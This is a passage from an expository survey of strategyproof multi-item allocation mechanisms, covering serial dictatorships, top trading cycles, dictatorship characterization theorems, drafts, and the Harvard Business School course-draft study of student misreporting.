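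The loss depends on whether students also agree on how much the courses are worth. If their values are identical, nothing is lost. The loss is largest when students rank the courses similarly but differ in how much they care, because the rankings then don't show who values the popular courses most. Caragiannis and colleagues note that no mechanism of their kind can guarantee anything useful if values have no limit and their distribution may depend on both the agent and the item. One agent's value for one item could then make up almost all of the total.

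Random Survivors has a further weakness when tastes are correlated, because it uses no information about second choices. Suppose 100 students take ten courses each from a list of 1,000, and all have the same ten favorites. For 99 of them, ten other courses are almost as good, with a different ten for each student. Students place no value on any other courses. If each course a student values is worth about 1 to that student, the best total is about 1,000. Random Survivors achieves only about 20 if the planner distributes the leftover courses at random. A serial dictatorship achieves at least 990, as long as students don't take courses that are worthless to them. The planner could avoid most of the loss under Random Survivors by letting students choose in turn from the leftovers.

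Asking agents a few questions about their values can also help. Amanatidis and colleagues (2020) study one-item problems in which agents agree on which items belong in the top tier, the next tier and so on, but may rank the items within a tier differently. A mechanism can then achieve a distortion on the order of √n by asking each agent for two values, or on the order of n^(1/3) by asking for three. It asks how much each agent values their least preferred item in each of the upper tiers, since every other item in that tier must be worth at least as much to them.

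## Why strategyproofness leaves little but dictatorship

When agents take K items each, RSD may satisfy only one agent in K, or fewer. To do better, a planner could look for another mechanism that gives agents no reason to lie. Many such mechanisms exist when each agent takes only one item. The best known is top trading cycles, which Shapley and Scarf published in 1974 and credited to David Gale.

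Each agent starts as the provisional owner of one item and points to the owner of her favorite item, who may be herself. Everyone points to someone, so at least one cycle must form. The agents in a cycle each take their favorite item and leave, and the others repeat the process with the remaining items.

An agent who leaves in the third round gets her favorite among the remaining items. Every item she prefers to it was taken in an earlier round, in a cycle that didn't include her and would have formed whatever she reported, so she can't gain by lying. The result is also Pareto efficient, for the same reason as under a serial dictatorship. The mechanism is nonbossy, meaning that an agent can't change what others receive by changing her report unless her own bundle also changes.

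A serial dictatorship has these three properties too, but top trading cycles also guarantees every agent an item at least as good as the one she started with. In 2017, Pycia and Ünver described every one-item mechanism with all three properties. But Root and Ahn proved that when agents may take up to K items and K is at least two, the only efficient mechanisms in which no group of agents can gain by lying together are sequential dictatorships. In a sequential dictatorship, one agent always takes her best bundle first, her choice may determine who goes second, the first two choices may determine who goes third, and so on. A serial dictatorship is the special case in which the order never changes.

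### Why trading bundles rewards lies

Suppose agent 1 starts with items a and b, agent 2 starts with c and d, and each must end up with two items. Both have lexicographic preferences. Agent 1 ranks the items c, d, a, b, and agent 2 ranks them a, c, d, b.

We can try running top trading cycles one item at a time, with each agent leaving once she has received two. In the first round, agent 1 points to c and agent 2 points to a, so they trade. Agent 2 would like c next, but she has just given it away. She keeps d, and agent 1 keeps b.

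Agent 2 does better by pretending that c is her favorite. She then keeps c in the first round and trades d for a in the second.

| Agent 2 reports | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, d, b (honest) | {b,c} | {a,d} |
| c, a, d, b | {b,d} | {a,c} |

An agent with one item has only that item to trade, but an agent with two cares which one she gives up, and her report affects which one it is.

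A cleverer way of trading doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the planner always wants an efficient allocation that leaves neither agent worse off than with her starting bundle. At the honest rankings, three allocations qualify, and they give agent 2 {a,b}, {a,c} or {a,d}. Whichever the planner chooses, someone can gain by lying:

- If agent 2 gets {a,b} or {a,d}, she can report c, a, d, b. According to that ranking, only {a,c} and {c,d} are as good as her starting bundle. Agent 1 would rather have {b,d} than {a,b}, so the planner must give agent 2 {a,c}.
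- If agent 2 gets {a,c}, agent 1 gets {b,d}. She can report c, a, b, d, as if she had no use for d. The only efficient allocation that now leaves neither agent worse off gives her {b,c}, which she prefers.

Each agent can get a better deal by misstating which trades she would accept. In *Centralized Allocation in Multiple Markets*, Monte and Tumennasan (2015) cite a general result by Konishi, Quint and Wako that when items come in types and each agent starts with one of each, no strategyproof and efficient mechanism can guarantee every agent a bundle at least as good as her starting one. A dictatorship removes the incentive to misstate because the agent who picks first doesn't have to bargain with anyone.

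### The characterization theorems

The closest result to this problem is Hatfield's theorem, which covers agents who have responsive preferences and each receive exactly K items. In that setting, every mechanism that is strategyproof, Pareto efficient and nonbossy is a sequential dictatorship. If the mechanism must also be neutral, only serial dictatorships remain. Neutrality means that renaming the items changes only the names in the allocation, so the choice of the next agent can't depend on which items earlier agents took.

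Pápai's 2001 theorem shows that when agents can have any strict ranking of bundles, only sequential dictatorships satisfy strategyproofness, nonbossiness and citizen sovereignty. Citizen sovereignty, a weak condition that the theorem uses instead of efficiency, means that every allocation is the outcome for some set of reports. Only serial dictatorships remain under a stronger version of nonbossiness, in which an agent can't change how the others divide a set of items among themselves without changing the set.

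For responsive and separable preferences, Ehlers and Klaus proved that sequential dictatorships are the only efficient mechanisms under which no group can gain by lying together. Only serial dictatorships remain if a change in the available items must also affect all agents in the same direction.

The earlier paper *Strategyproof multiple assignment using quotas* (Pápai, 2000) lets the mechanism decide how many items each agent takes. It requires the mechanism to be strategyproof, nonbossy, efficient and neutral. If agents always prefer a larger bundle to a smaller one, the mechanism must be a serial dictatorship, with any fixed quotas. All such quotas are efficient because nobody would accept fewer items in a trade, so agents could only trade bundles of equal size, and each agent already has her best available bundle of that size. If agents merely prefer having an extra item to not having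 it, someone may want to trade one good item for two lesser ones. Efficiency then requires that every agent except the first take at most one item.

When items come in types and each agent receives at most one item of each type, Monte and Tumennasan proved that only sequential dictatorships are strategyproof, efficient and nonbossy on any domain that includes all lexicographic preferences. Their theorem requires at least as many items of each type as there are agents. If there are no more items in total than agents, the planner can instead give each agent at most one item and use a one-item trading mechanism.

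Giving up efficiency doesn't help much if the mechanism must still be neutral. Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024), in *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, proved that the only strategyproof, nonbossy and neutral mechanisms are serial dictatorships with fixed quotas, even if the planner may throw items away. As they note, Svensson had proved a similar result for the case where each agent gets one item. Svensson's result doesn't rule out top trading cycles, which isn't neutral because its outcome depends on who starts with which item.

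| Work | Items per agent | Preferences | Required besides strategyproofness and nonbossiness | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatfield | exactly K | responsive | efficiency | sequential dictatorships (serial if neutral) |
| Root and Ahn | at most K | any strict ranking | efficiency | sequential dictatorships |
| Pápai, 2001 | no limit | any strict ranking | citizen sovereignty | sequential dictatorships |
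| Ehlers and Klaus | no limit | responsive and separable | efficiency | sequential dictatorships |
| Monte and Tumennasan | at most one of each type | any domain containing the lexicographic | efficiency | sequential dictatorships |
| Pápai, 2000 | up to the mechanism | larger bundles always better | efficiency, neutrality | serial dictatorships with any quotas |
| Pápai, 2000 | up to the mechanism | extra items always welcome | efficiency, neutrality | the same, but only the first agent may take more than one item |
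| Hosseini and Larson | individual quotas | lexicographic | efficiency for the number of items assigned, neutrality | serial dictatorships with those quotas |
| Babaioff and Manaker Morag | up to the mechanism | any domain containing the lexicographic in which item names don't matter | neutrality | serial dictatorships with any quotas |

Root and Ahn and Ehlers and Klaus assume that no group can gain by lying together, which implies both strategyproofness and nonbossiness.

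### How one proof works

The main steps of Monte and Tumennasan's proof for two agents, slightly simplified here, show how the requirements combine. Two lecturers must each teach one undergraduate course, a or b, and one graduate course, c or d. Their preferences are lexicographic. Lecturer 1 ranks the courses c, a, d, b, and lecturer 2 ranks them d, a, c, b.

In an efficient allocation, each lecturer gets the graduate course she prefers, since otherwise they would swap. Both prefer a to b, so the mechanism has to choose who gets a. Suppose it chooses lecturer 1. She then has {a,c}, and lecturer 2 has {b,d}. Now suppose lecturer 2 changes her report while lecturer 1 keeps hers.

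1. Lecturer 2 reports a, d, c, b. If this got her {a,d}, she would have gained by reporting it before, so strategyproofness rules that out. She still prefers d to c, so efficiency still gives her d. She therefore gets {b,d} again.
2. Lecturer 2 reports a, c, d, b. If this got her a, she would have gained by reporting it in step 1, when she cared most about a. So she gets b. If she got {b,c}, lecturer 1 would have {a,d}, and both would gain by exchanging their whole bundles, because lecturer 1 cares most about c and lecturer 2 most about a. Efficiency rules this out, which leaves {b,d}.
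3. In step 2, {b,d} is lecturer 2's last choice. If any other report got her a different bundle, she would use it. So she gets {b,d} whatever she reports, as long as lecturer 1 reports c, a, d, b.
4. Lecturer 1 can therefore always get {a,c} by reporting c, a, d, b. Strategyproofness then requires that she get {a,c} whenever it is her favorite bundle.

If the mechanism had given a to lecturer 2, the same argument would have let her always claim {a,d}. We can repeat the argument for the other contested courses. The same lecturer must win every time, since otherwise both could claim the same course at once. She therefore always gets her favorite bundle.

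The exchange of whole bundles in step 2 has no counterpart when each agent gets one item. This exchange forces the mechanism to give lecturer 2 her last choice, which gives lecturer 1 control.

When two agents split four items equally and may rank bundles in any way, choosing an allocation is like holding an election with six candidates, because agent 1's bundle determines agent 2's. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule under which at least three candidates can win must be a dictatorship. Monte and Tumennasan use this argument for their smallest case, which has four possible allocations. If two agents get one item each, there are only two possible allocations, too few for the theorem to apply.

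Neither argument has to assume nonbossiness, because with two agents it follows from efficiency. Once we know one agent's bundle, at most one bundle for the other is efficient. With three or more agents, nonbossiness is a separate requirement. Monte and Tumennasan give an example in which agent 1 always picks first, and her second-favorite bundle determines whether agent 2 or agent 3 picks next. This mechanism is strategyproof and efficient, but it isn't a sequential dictatorship, because agent 1 can change who picks next without changing what she takes.

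### Is nonbossiness a reasonable requirement?

Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, examined the usual justifications for nonbossiness and found most of them weak, although the name suggests that it protects agents from being pushed around.

Nonbossiness is a weak fairness requirement, because a mechanism that always gives everything to the same agent satisfies it. Bossiness also doesn't have to benefit the bossy agent. In the example Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein used to introduce the idea in 1981, one agent's preferences determine which of two others receives everything, and she never gets anything.

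Preventing collusion is a better reason to require nonbossiness. In Monte and Tumennasan's example, agent 3 could pay agent 1 to report a different second-favorite bundle, and agent 1 would lose nothing by doing so. But Thomson argues that a planner who worries about such deals should also worry about two agents lying together, and should rule that out directly. Ehlers and Klaus do so, as do Root and Ahn. The two approaches differ little here, because under the preferences in Pápai's quota paper, strategyproofness and nonbossiness together ensure that no group can gain by lying.

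This protection doesn't extend to agents who trade afterwards, even under a serial dictatorship. Hosseini and Larson give an example in which three agents take one item each in the order 1, 2, 3. Agent 1 ranks the items a, c, b, agent 2 ranks them c, b, a, and agent 3 ranks them c, a, b. If all are honest, they get a, c and b respectively. But agent 1 can take c instead, which leaves b for agent 2 and a for agent 3, and then swap with agent 3. Agent 1 still ends up with a, while agent 3 gets c instead of b and agent 2 is worse off with b instead of c.

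Thomson concludes that the main reason to assume nonbossiness is convenience, because it makes the possible mechanisms simple enough to describe. The assumption also excludes some good mechanisms. A second-price auction is bossy because the runner-up can change the price the winner pays by changing her own bid, while still getting nothing herself. Deferred acceptance, a standard mechanism for assigning pupils to schools, is also bossy.

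We don't know exactly what else becomes possible without nonbossiness. Monte and Tumennasan conjecture, but could not prove, that the efficient and strategyproof mechanisms are only slightly more general than sequential dictatorships, with the order also depending on the reported preferences of agents who have already chosen. Root and Ahn note that the full set of such mechanisms is unknown even when each agent gets only one item. Klaus and Miyagawa (2002), in *Strategy-proofness, solidarity, and consistency for multiple assignment problems*, tried other requirements instead of nonbossiness. One was consistency, which requires that if some agents leave with their bundles and the planner reruns the mechanism, the remaining agents get the same bundles as before. The others required that a change in one agent's preferences, or in the set of agents, affect everyone else in the same direction.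 In most cases, only serial dictatorships remained, which suggests that nonbossiness isn't the main reason for the negative results.

### When separate trading works

Trading mechanisms can work again if preferences are restricted. One such restriction is that items come in two types and every agent cares first about the same type. Monte and Tumennasan give the example of families with two children who each need a school place. If every family puts the older child's school first, the planner can run top trading cycles separately for the older and the younger children. The combined mechanism is strategyproof, efficient and nonbossy. No family would accept a worse school for the older child in return for a better one for the younger, so no exchange across the two markets can benefit everyone involved.

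If families disagree about which child's school matters more, they can gain by trading places across markets, and running the markets separately can miss these trades. Strategyproofness still holds as long as preferences are additive. The planner can then let agents choose undergraduate courses in one order and graduate courses in the reverse order, which is fairer than a serial dictatorship but not always efficient.

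The separation between types is essential here. In a draft, agents pick repeatedly from one common pool and may gain by lying, as the earlier example with two copies of each agent showed. Caspari keeps a draft strategyproof by having agents choose from a separate set of items in each round. One can also weaken strategyproofness, for instance by requiring only that the gains from lying vanish in large markets.

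### Letting late agents take more items

Giving early agents smaller quotas can reduce their advantage in a serial dictatorship, as the earlier example with two agents and five items showed. Bouveret and colleagues call the version with quotas a constrained serial dictatorship and compute the best quotas for several objectives.

In one of their examples, three agents divide seven items. All rankings are equally likely, and an agent values her favorite item at 7, her second choice at 6, and so on down to 1. Suppose she picks two items after others have taken three. On average, the best of the four remaining items is worth 6.4 to her and the second best 4.8, so she expects 11.2. The quotas with the highest expected total and those that are best for the worst-off agent are:

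| Quotas | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 18 | 11.2 | 8 | 37.2 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 37 |

Moving one item from the first agent's quota to the last agent's raises the lowest expected value by half and barely reduces the group's total. Maximizing the total requires quotas that favor the first agent, because she has the widest choice and so gains the most from an extra pick.

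Large problems have too many possible sets of quotas to check them all in a reasonable time. Even five agents and 17 items allow 5,985. Bouveret and colleagues therefore work backward from the last agent. An agent's expected value depends only on how many items are gone and how many she may take, so for each number of items already gone, they can find the best quotas for the last two agents, then for the last three, and so on. Their program took about a minute for 40 agents and 500 items.

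They also proved that at least one set of quotas that is best for the worst-off agent never decreases along the line. If an agent has a larger quota than the next agent, the planner can swap the two quotas. Both agents then expect at least as much as the later agent did before, so the lowest expected value doesn't fall. For any fixed number of agents, these quotas bring everyone's expected value close to an equal share as the number of items grows. If values are lexicographic, however, the last agent may need almost all of the items to compensate for going last.

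Agents who pick late need more compensation when tastes are similar. If all three agents in the example have the same ranking, quotas of 2, 2 and 3 give them 13, 9 and 6. The worst-off agent then does best under quotas of 1, 2 and 4, which give the three agents 7, 11 and 10.

To see what values and tastes might look like in practice, Bouveret and colleagues asked 54 people to rate 12 ice cream flavors from 0 to 100. The average rating fell fairly evenly, from 91.4 for the favorite to 41 for the sixth choice and 5.3 for the last. Agreement between participants was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (independent tastes) to 1 (identical tastes). A planner who assumed independent tastes would therefore give too little to agents who pick late.

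These results concern averages over possible rankings, and particular cases can be much worse. Suppose ten agents take ten of 100 items each, with values from 100 down to 1. Bouveret and colleagues' bounds imply that for some rankings, the best picking order gives the worst-off agent more than 15 times as much value as the worst order does. The total value across agents differs by a factor of less than two.

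Quotas also can't guarantee fairness for every set of preferences. Babaioff and Manaker Morag considered EF1, under which any envy disappears when we remove one item from the envied bundle. Suppose an agent other than the last takes two items, and the next agent has the same ranking. If we remove one item, the next agent may still value the other more than everything she receives. So everyone except the last agent can take only one item. The last agent can take at most two, since otherwise agents who value all items about equally would envy her. The mechanism can therefore assign at most n + 1 items. With five agents and 100 items, it must leave at least 94 unassigned. Agents who take turns picking one item at a time can satisfy EF1 while assigning everything, but only if they pick honestly.

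Babaioff and Manaker Morag found a similar result for the maximin share, which is the most value an agent could secure by dividing the items into one bundle per agent and receiving the worst bundle. With five agents and 1,000 items, no strategyproof, nonbossy and neutral mechanism can guarantee agents with additive values more than 1/498 of that share. A simple procedure that isn't strategyproof guarantees half of the share if agents are honest.

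Quotas that help late agents can also make the allocation inefficient unless preferences are lexicographic. In the earlier example, an agent picked one of three items but would rather have had the other two. Under additive preferences, a serial dictatorship with quotas is efficient at every profile only if it assigns all the items and everyone after the first agent takes at most one. The first agent then gets all the extra items, whereas a fairer rule would give them to later agents.

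When everyone must receive exactly K items, the planner can't adjust the quotas, but she can still draw the order at random. Hosseini and Larson proved that a random order prevents envy among agents with lexicographic preferences if they also compare lotteries lexicographically, looking first at the chance of getting their favorite item and considering the next item only when those chances are equal.

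## Picking one item at a time

In a serial dictatorship with bundles, the first agent takes all K of her items before anyone else takes one. In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, Budish and Cantillon (2012) attribute the poor results of random serial dictatorship (RSD) to what they call callousness, where early agents fill their bundles with items they barely want, even when someone later in line wants those items most. In the worst case, this satisfies only about one agent in K or fewer. The University of Massachusetts Amherst still allocates courses by a version of serial dictatorship, according to *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025).

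The obvious alternative is a draft, in which agents take turns picking one item at a time. Suppose Ann and Bob each take two of four courses, and their values for the courses add up:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob | 4 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

If Ann picks both of her courses first, she takes a and b, worth 14 to her, and leaves Bob with c and d, worth 4 to him. She gains only 1 by taking b instead of c, but Bob loses 9 because he would otherwise have had b and d.

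In a draft where Ann picks first and last and Bob picks second and third, Ann takes a, Bob takes b and d, and Ann takes c. Each gets a value of 13. Under RSD, each gets 14 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 9.

### Efficient after the draw, poor before it

Both of RSD's possible allocations in this example are Pareto efficient, because whoever wins the coin toss gets their favorite bundle and would refuse any trade. Before the toss, however, both Ann and Bob would prefer the result of the draft to the lottery.

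They would prefer the draft even if they were risk-neutral, since 13 is more than the lottery's average of 9. RSD gives Ann each course with probability 1/2, so on average she gets 0.5 of her favorite course, 1 of her top two and 1.5 of her top three. The draft gives her 1, 1 and 2, so it is better for her under any additive values that fit her ranking, and the same is true for Bob. RSD can therefore be ordinally inefficient with only two agents when each gets two items, whereas it takes at least four agents when each gets one.

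The gap grows with K. Suppose n agents each take K of nK items, and all rankings are equally likely. Under RSD, the agent in position t finds (t − 1)K items gone, so her favorite is still available with probability 1 − (t − 1)/n. In the first round of a draft, only t − 1 items are gone, and the probability is 1 − (t − 1)/(nK). Averaged over all positions, the shares of agents who get their favorite are

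1 − (n − 1)/(2n) under RSD and 1 − (n − 1)/(2nK) under a draft.

A draft and RSD are identical when each agent takes one item. When many agents take ten items each, about 95% get their favorite under a draft, compared with about 50% under RSD.

Callousness also remains a problem when each course has many places, the case where the difference between RSD and PS disappears for single items. Suppose each student takes ten courses and everyone wants the same ten popular ones, each with room for 30% of the students. Every ranking of these ten courses is equally common among students. Students value their favorite at 10, the next at 9, and so on down to 1, and value all other courses at almost nothing.

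In a draft, the popular courses last three rounds, and every student gets her three favorites, worth 27. Under RSD, the first 30% of students take all ten popular courses, worth 55, and the rest get none, for an average of 16.5. On average, a student gets three popular courses either way, but RSD gives her fewer of her top three and more of the ones she likes least.

Budish and Cantillon (2011) prove a general version in their *Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"*. They assume that values are additive and that courses fall into tiers, with everyone preferring the higher tiers and demand spread evenly within each tier. Under these assumptions, mechanisms that give everyone an n-th course before anyone gets the next one are at least as good for every student as callous mechanisms, even if students don't mind risk.

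A draft can also reduce the loss in the earlier block example, where K agents share a favorite bundle and each has her own block as second choice. With additive values, each agent takes one of the K shared items in the first round and then takes the rest from her own block, where nobody competes with her. The group loses essentially no value, while RSD with K = 4 loses 3/16 of it.

The draft's advantage depends on items having value separately. In the earlier example of a lecture course and its lab, a student in a draft may get one without the other, whereas students who pick early under RSD can be sure of getting both.

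### The Harvard Business School draft

Harvard Business School introduced a draft in the mid-1990s to divide about 9,000 places in elective courses among about 900 second-year students, who take ten courses each. Budish and Cantillon (2010) describe it in the working version of *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*:

1. Each student submits a ranking of up to 30 courses.
2. A computer puts the students in random order.
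3. Going down this order, the computer gives each student the highest-ranked course on her list that still has a place.
4. In the second round it goes back up the order, so the student who picked last now picks first. It continues to reverse direction until it has completed ten rounds.
5. Students may then drop courses and add others that have free places, in a new random order. The computer doesn't look for trades between students.

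Reversing the order prevents one student from always picking before another. But the draft gives students a reason to lie, as in this example adapted from the same paper. Three students, X, Y and Z, each take two of four courses, and each course has two places. X ranks the courses a, b, c, d; Y ranks them b, a, c, d; and Z ranks them a, c, d, b.

If everyone is honest, X and Z fill course a in the first round while Y takes b. Y would like a next, but it is full. Now suppose Y puts a first on her list. The result depends on who is last in the random order:

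| | X gets | Y gets | Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is honest | {a,b} | {b,c} | {a,c} |
| Y puts a first, X is last | {b,c} | {a,b} | {a,c} |
| Y puts a first, Z is last | {a,b} | {a,b} | {c,d} |
| Y puts a first, Y is last | {a,b} | {b,c} | {a,c} |

Y gets her two favorite courses two thirds of the time and never does worse than if she had been honest. Course b is still available in the second round, so she doesn't need to pick it first.

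Students can take advantage of this with little information. Budish and Cantillon show that a student can take her true top ten and move all the courses that might fill up ahead of those that never do, without otherwise changing the order. If the class is large and her preferences are responsive, she does at least as well as by being honest, whatever the random order. Postponing a course that never fills up doesn't risk losing it, and it lets her request the others a round earlier.

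Students would gain nothing by lying if they all had the same ranking, because nobody could rank the popular courses any higher. They would also gain nothing if all the courses that fill up were equally popular. They have an incentive to lie when their tastes are partly similar, as students' tastes usually are.

If many students lie, all of them can end up worse off. In another of the paper's examples, 30% of students rank course a first and b second, 40% rank b first and a second, and 30% want only b. Each student takes two courses and can always fill empty slots with other courses. Course a has room for 60% of the students and b for 80%. If everyone is honest, the first group always gets a and has a 1/3 chance of also getting b.

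Suppose the first group asks for course b first, so everyone competes for it in the first round. The first group's chance of getting both courses rises to 66%, but its students miss course a 14% of the time. If they value both courses together at 4, course a with a filler course at 3.4, and course b with a filler course at 0.8, their expected value falls from 3.60 to 3.43. The other two groups also lose. Yet no student in the first group would gain by returning to honesty on her own, because course b would be full by the second round and she would get course a with a filler course, worth 3.4 rather than 3.43.

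This also leaves some students in the first group with b but not a, and some in the second group with a but not b. They would like to swap, but the add-and-drop phase doesn't arrange it.

### Finding out what students really wanted

Mechanisms normally record only what people report, so it is hard to measure how much they lie. In May 2005, however, Harvard ran a voluntary survey asking students for their five favorite courses. The answers could affect the size of some courses but not who got into them. The real draft followed in July, after a compulsory trial run that showed students which courses were likely to fill up. Budish and Cantillon could compare the survey and draft lists of 456 students, about half of the class.

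Demand differed significantly between May and July for 41 of 83 courses. Among the 47 courses that had places left in the trial run, 26 had lower demand in July and none had higher. Among the 12 courses with the most excess demand, seven had higher demand in July and none had lower.

Students might have changed their minds after seeing which courses were popular. To check this, Budish and Cantillon ran their own survey the following January, when students had nothing left to gain by lying. Demand differed significantly from May for only 16% of courses, so most of the July changes seem to have been temporary. Only 163 students answered, which makes differences harder to detect, but the changes that appeared showed no clear link to popularity.

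For each student, Budish and Cantillon then built a true ranking from her five May courses, followed by the rest of her July list in the order she submitted it. This treats everything below fifth place as honest, so it probably understates the lying. Some students' July lists made no sense as a strategy. In the main analysis, Budish and Cantillon assume that a student had changed her mind if she dropped one of her May favorites (141 cases) or moved a popular course down (42 cases).

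### What manipulation cost, and why RSD was still worse

With these rankings, Budish and Cantillon simulated the draft with honest reports, the draft with the reports students actually submitted, and RSD. The final figures in the appendix are:

| | Average rank of a student's ten courses | Gets her favorite course | Gets all ten favorites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, honest reports | 7.66 | 82.2% | 1.5% |
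| Draft, actual reports | 7.99 | 63.3% | 2.2% |
| RSD | 8.74 | 49.0% | 29.7% |

Lower ranks are better, and a student who gets her ten favorite courses has an average rank of 5.5. If everyone were honest, the draft would beat RSD by 1.08 ranks on average. Manipulation removes about 30% of that lead, but the draft remains well ahead. RSD gives far more students their ideal schedule than the draft does, but gives far fewer students their favorite course, as one would expect from callousness.

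Much of the loss from lying comes from the popular courses. According to the working version, the 12 courses with the most excess demand filled up after 2.6 rounds on average, compared with 3.8 under honest reports. Many of their places went to students who wanted something else more.

Under the actual reports, a computer could also find many exchanges of single courses that would benefit everyone involved. On average, these covered about 15% of all assigned places and 84% of students. The 15% figure is sensitive to mistakes in the constructed rankings. It fell to about 6% when Budish and Cantillon counted only exchanges that fit their theory of how students lie and excluded students whose lists suggested a change of mind.

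Rankings of single courses don't show how much students care about each course or how they feel about risk, so many students could benefit from the lying even if the averages suggest otherwise. Budish and Cantillon therefore compared the draft under honest and actual reports for each student separately. They simulated each version 100 times and tried to pair every schedule from one version with a schedule from the other that was at least as good under any responsive preferences. If they could pair all 100, the student was at least as well off under the second version, whatever her values and attitude to risk.

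Budish and Cantillon repeated this test with three other ways of constructing the true rankings. Between 38% and 41% of students were clearly better off when everyone was honest, and between 7% and 13% were clearly better off under the actual reports. The test was inconclusive for about half.

The same test is almost no help in comparing the draft with RSD, because a student who cares only about getting her ten favorite courses should prefer RSD, which gives her a much better chance of that. Settling the comparison requires further assumptions. If students care about the average rank of their courses and are neutral toward risk, between 81% and 93% prefer the draft, despite the misreporting. If they care above all about getting their favorite course, between 76% and 83% do. If they care about average rank and dislike risk, the comparison is clear for most students, and essentially none of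 those students prefer RSD.

The study covers one school in one year, and half of the students didn't answer the survey. A simulation with invented preferences doesn't depend on the survey. It has 1,000 students and 100 courses. The average rank is 15.3 when students draft honestly, 16.4 when they exaggerate the value of popular courses, and 20.0 under RSD.

### Letting a computer do the lying

Budish and Cantillon also designed a new version, the proxy draft. Students report their true rankings. After the computer draws the random order, a program chooses the best strategy for each student.

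The program needs data on when each course will fill up. It starts with the student's favorite course and reserves her latest turn before that course fills up. It then does the same for her second choice with her remaining turns, and so on, skipping any course she can't get. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, if Y isn't last in the random order, the program would use her first turn to pick *a* and her second to pick *b*.

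When courses fill up depends in turn on the strategies the program uses for the other students. The program therefore starts with the times from an honest draft, finds each student's best strategy, reruns the draft with these strategies and updates the times. It repeats these steps until the times stop changing. They don't always stop on their own, but with small random adjustments they always did on the Harvard data.

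In a large class, one student's report has almost no effect on when courses fill up, so she can do no better than report her true preferences. The resulting allocation also leaves no exchanges of single courses that would benefit everyone involved, for the same reason that PS leaves no cycle of mutually beneficial trades.

The proxy draft recovers only part of the loss. Among risk-neutral students who care about average rank, 60% do better under the proxy draft than under the original draft with actual reports, and 39% do worse. Compared with the original draft under honest reports, 43% do better and 56% do worse. The program removes mistakes and bad gambles, but it still picks popular courses early for students who prefer other courses. Budish's next design replaced turns with artificial money, which the Wharton School later used in its Course Match system.

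### Which order of turns is best?

Reversing the order in every second round is only one way to arrange a draft. Suppose agents A and B divide four items, each values them at 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the order of her ranking, and all rankings are equally likely. If both pick honestly, their expected values are:

| Order of turns | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| A, B, B, A | 6 | 6.25 | 12.25 |
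| A, B, A, B | 6.67 | 5.63 | 12.29 |

The last two orders differ only in who picks third. Two items are left then, and their values differ on average by 1.33 for A and by 1.25 for B, who has just taken the best of three, so A gains slightly more from choosing between them. Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh proved in 2013 that strict alternation maximizes the expected total for two agents and any number of items, if values fall in equal steps and all rankings are equally likely.

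Strict alternation has only a tiny advantage over the reversed order here, and it leaves the worse-off agent noticeably worse off, with an expected value of 5.63 instead of 6. A planner who cares about fairness would reasonably choose the order A, B, B, A.

Another option is to give each agent a single turn but let the second agent take more items, as in the constrained serial dictatorships discussed earlier. If A takes one item and B takes the other three, A expects 4 and B expects 7.5. Neither has a reason to lie, but the total falls to 11.5, less than if A picked two items and then B took the other two.

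Drafts also limit envy if values are additive and agents pick honestly. If everyone picks once per round, Ann picks in each round before Bob picks in the next, so she likes each of her picks at least as much as his pick in the following round. Any envy she feels would therefore disappear if Bob's first pick were removed, so the allocation is EF1 whether or not the order reverses between rounds.

When agents alternate picks, honest picking is no longer optimal, as the earlier example with two copies of each agent showed. If two agents know each other's rankings, they can find their best picks by working backward from the last pick, as Kohler and Chandrasekaran described in 1971. In the earlier example, X ranks the items a, b, c, d, Y ranks them b, c, d, a, and the order is X, Y, X, Y.

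- Y makes the last pick and gets the item X likes least, d.
- X makes the third pick and gets the item Y likes least among the other three, a.
- Y makes the second pick and gets c, which X likes less than b.
- X takes b first.

X ends up with a and b, the same result as when her first copy asked for b.

### Booster drafts

The dictatorship theorems leave little room for a strategyproof draft in which agents pick from one common pool. Caspari (2020), in *Booster Draft Mechanism for Multi-Object Assignment*, avoids the problem by dividing the pool. The planner splits the nK items into K groups of n items, called boosters after the card packs in *Magic: The Gathering*. Each agent picks one item from each group, and each group has its own picking order.

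Within a group, this is a serial dictatorship in which each agent gets one item, so an agent can't get a better item by lying. Her pick in one group also doesn't affect what she can get in another. If her preferences are responsive, taking the best available item in every group gives her the best bundle she could get.

In a balanced booster draft, each agent picks before any given other agent in about half of the groups. The planner can arrange this by reversing the order from one group to the next. Any envy then disappears if we remove the best half of the items from the envied bundle and the worst half from the envious agent's own, rounding up if K is odd. This guarantee is much weaker than EF1 when K is large. With ten items each, we may have to remove five from each bundle.

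The mechanism's performance depends on how the items are grouped. Suppose the planner in Ann and Bob's example puts b and c in one group and a and d in the other. Ann picks first from the first group and takes b, which leaves c for Bob. Bob picks first from the second group and takes a, which leaves d for Ann. Each gets a bundle worth 5, but both would get 13 if they swapped. Even RSD gives each of them 9 on average. If the groups are {a,b} and {c,d} instead, both get 13 whoever picks first.

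Caspari proved that this weakness extends beyond booster drafts. With responsive preferences and a common pool, no mechanism can at once rule out all beneficial exchanges of single items, meet the same limit on envy, and prevent lies that bring an agent a clearly better bundle. This holds even if the mechanism allows lies whose benefit is less clear.

The problem is easier when the items are already divided into groups. Caspari's example is an economics department whose graduate students must each teach one course in the fall and one in the spring. Students can't exchange a fall course for a spring one, so the two semesters are natural boosters, and the draft leaves no beneficial exchanges within either semester. Using students' rankings from 2018, Caspari found that a balanced booster draft would have been fairer and more efficient than the department's actual assignment. It would also have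 been fairer than a serial dictatorship and about as efficient.

Some opportunities to trade remain even here. Students who care about different semesters might gain by exchanging their whole schedules, like the families who disagreed about which child's school mattered more.

### Trading priority between two markets

Paired serial dictatorship addresses this problem for two separate markets, such as courses and dormitory rooms. Students signal which market matters more to them, and a student who gets higher priority in one market gets lower priority in the other.

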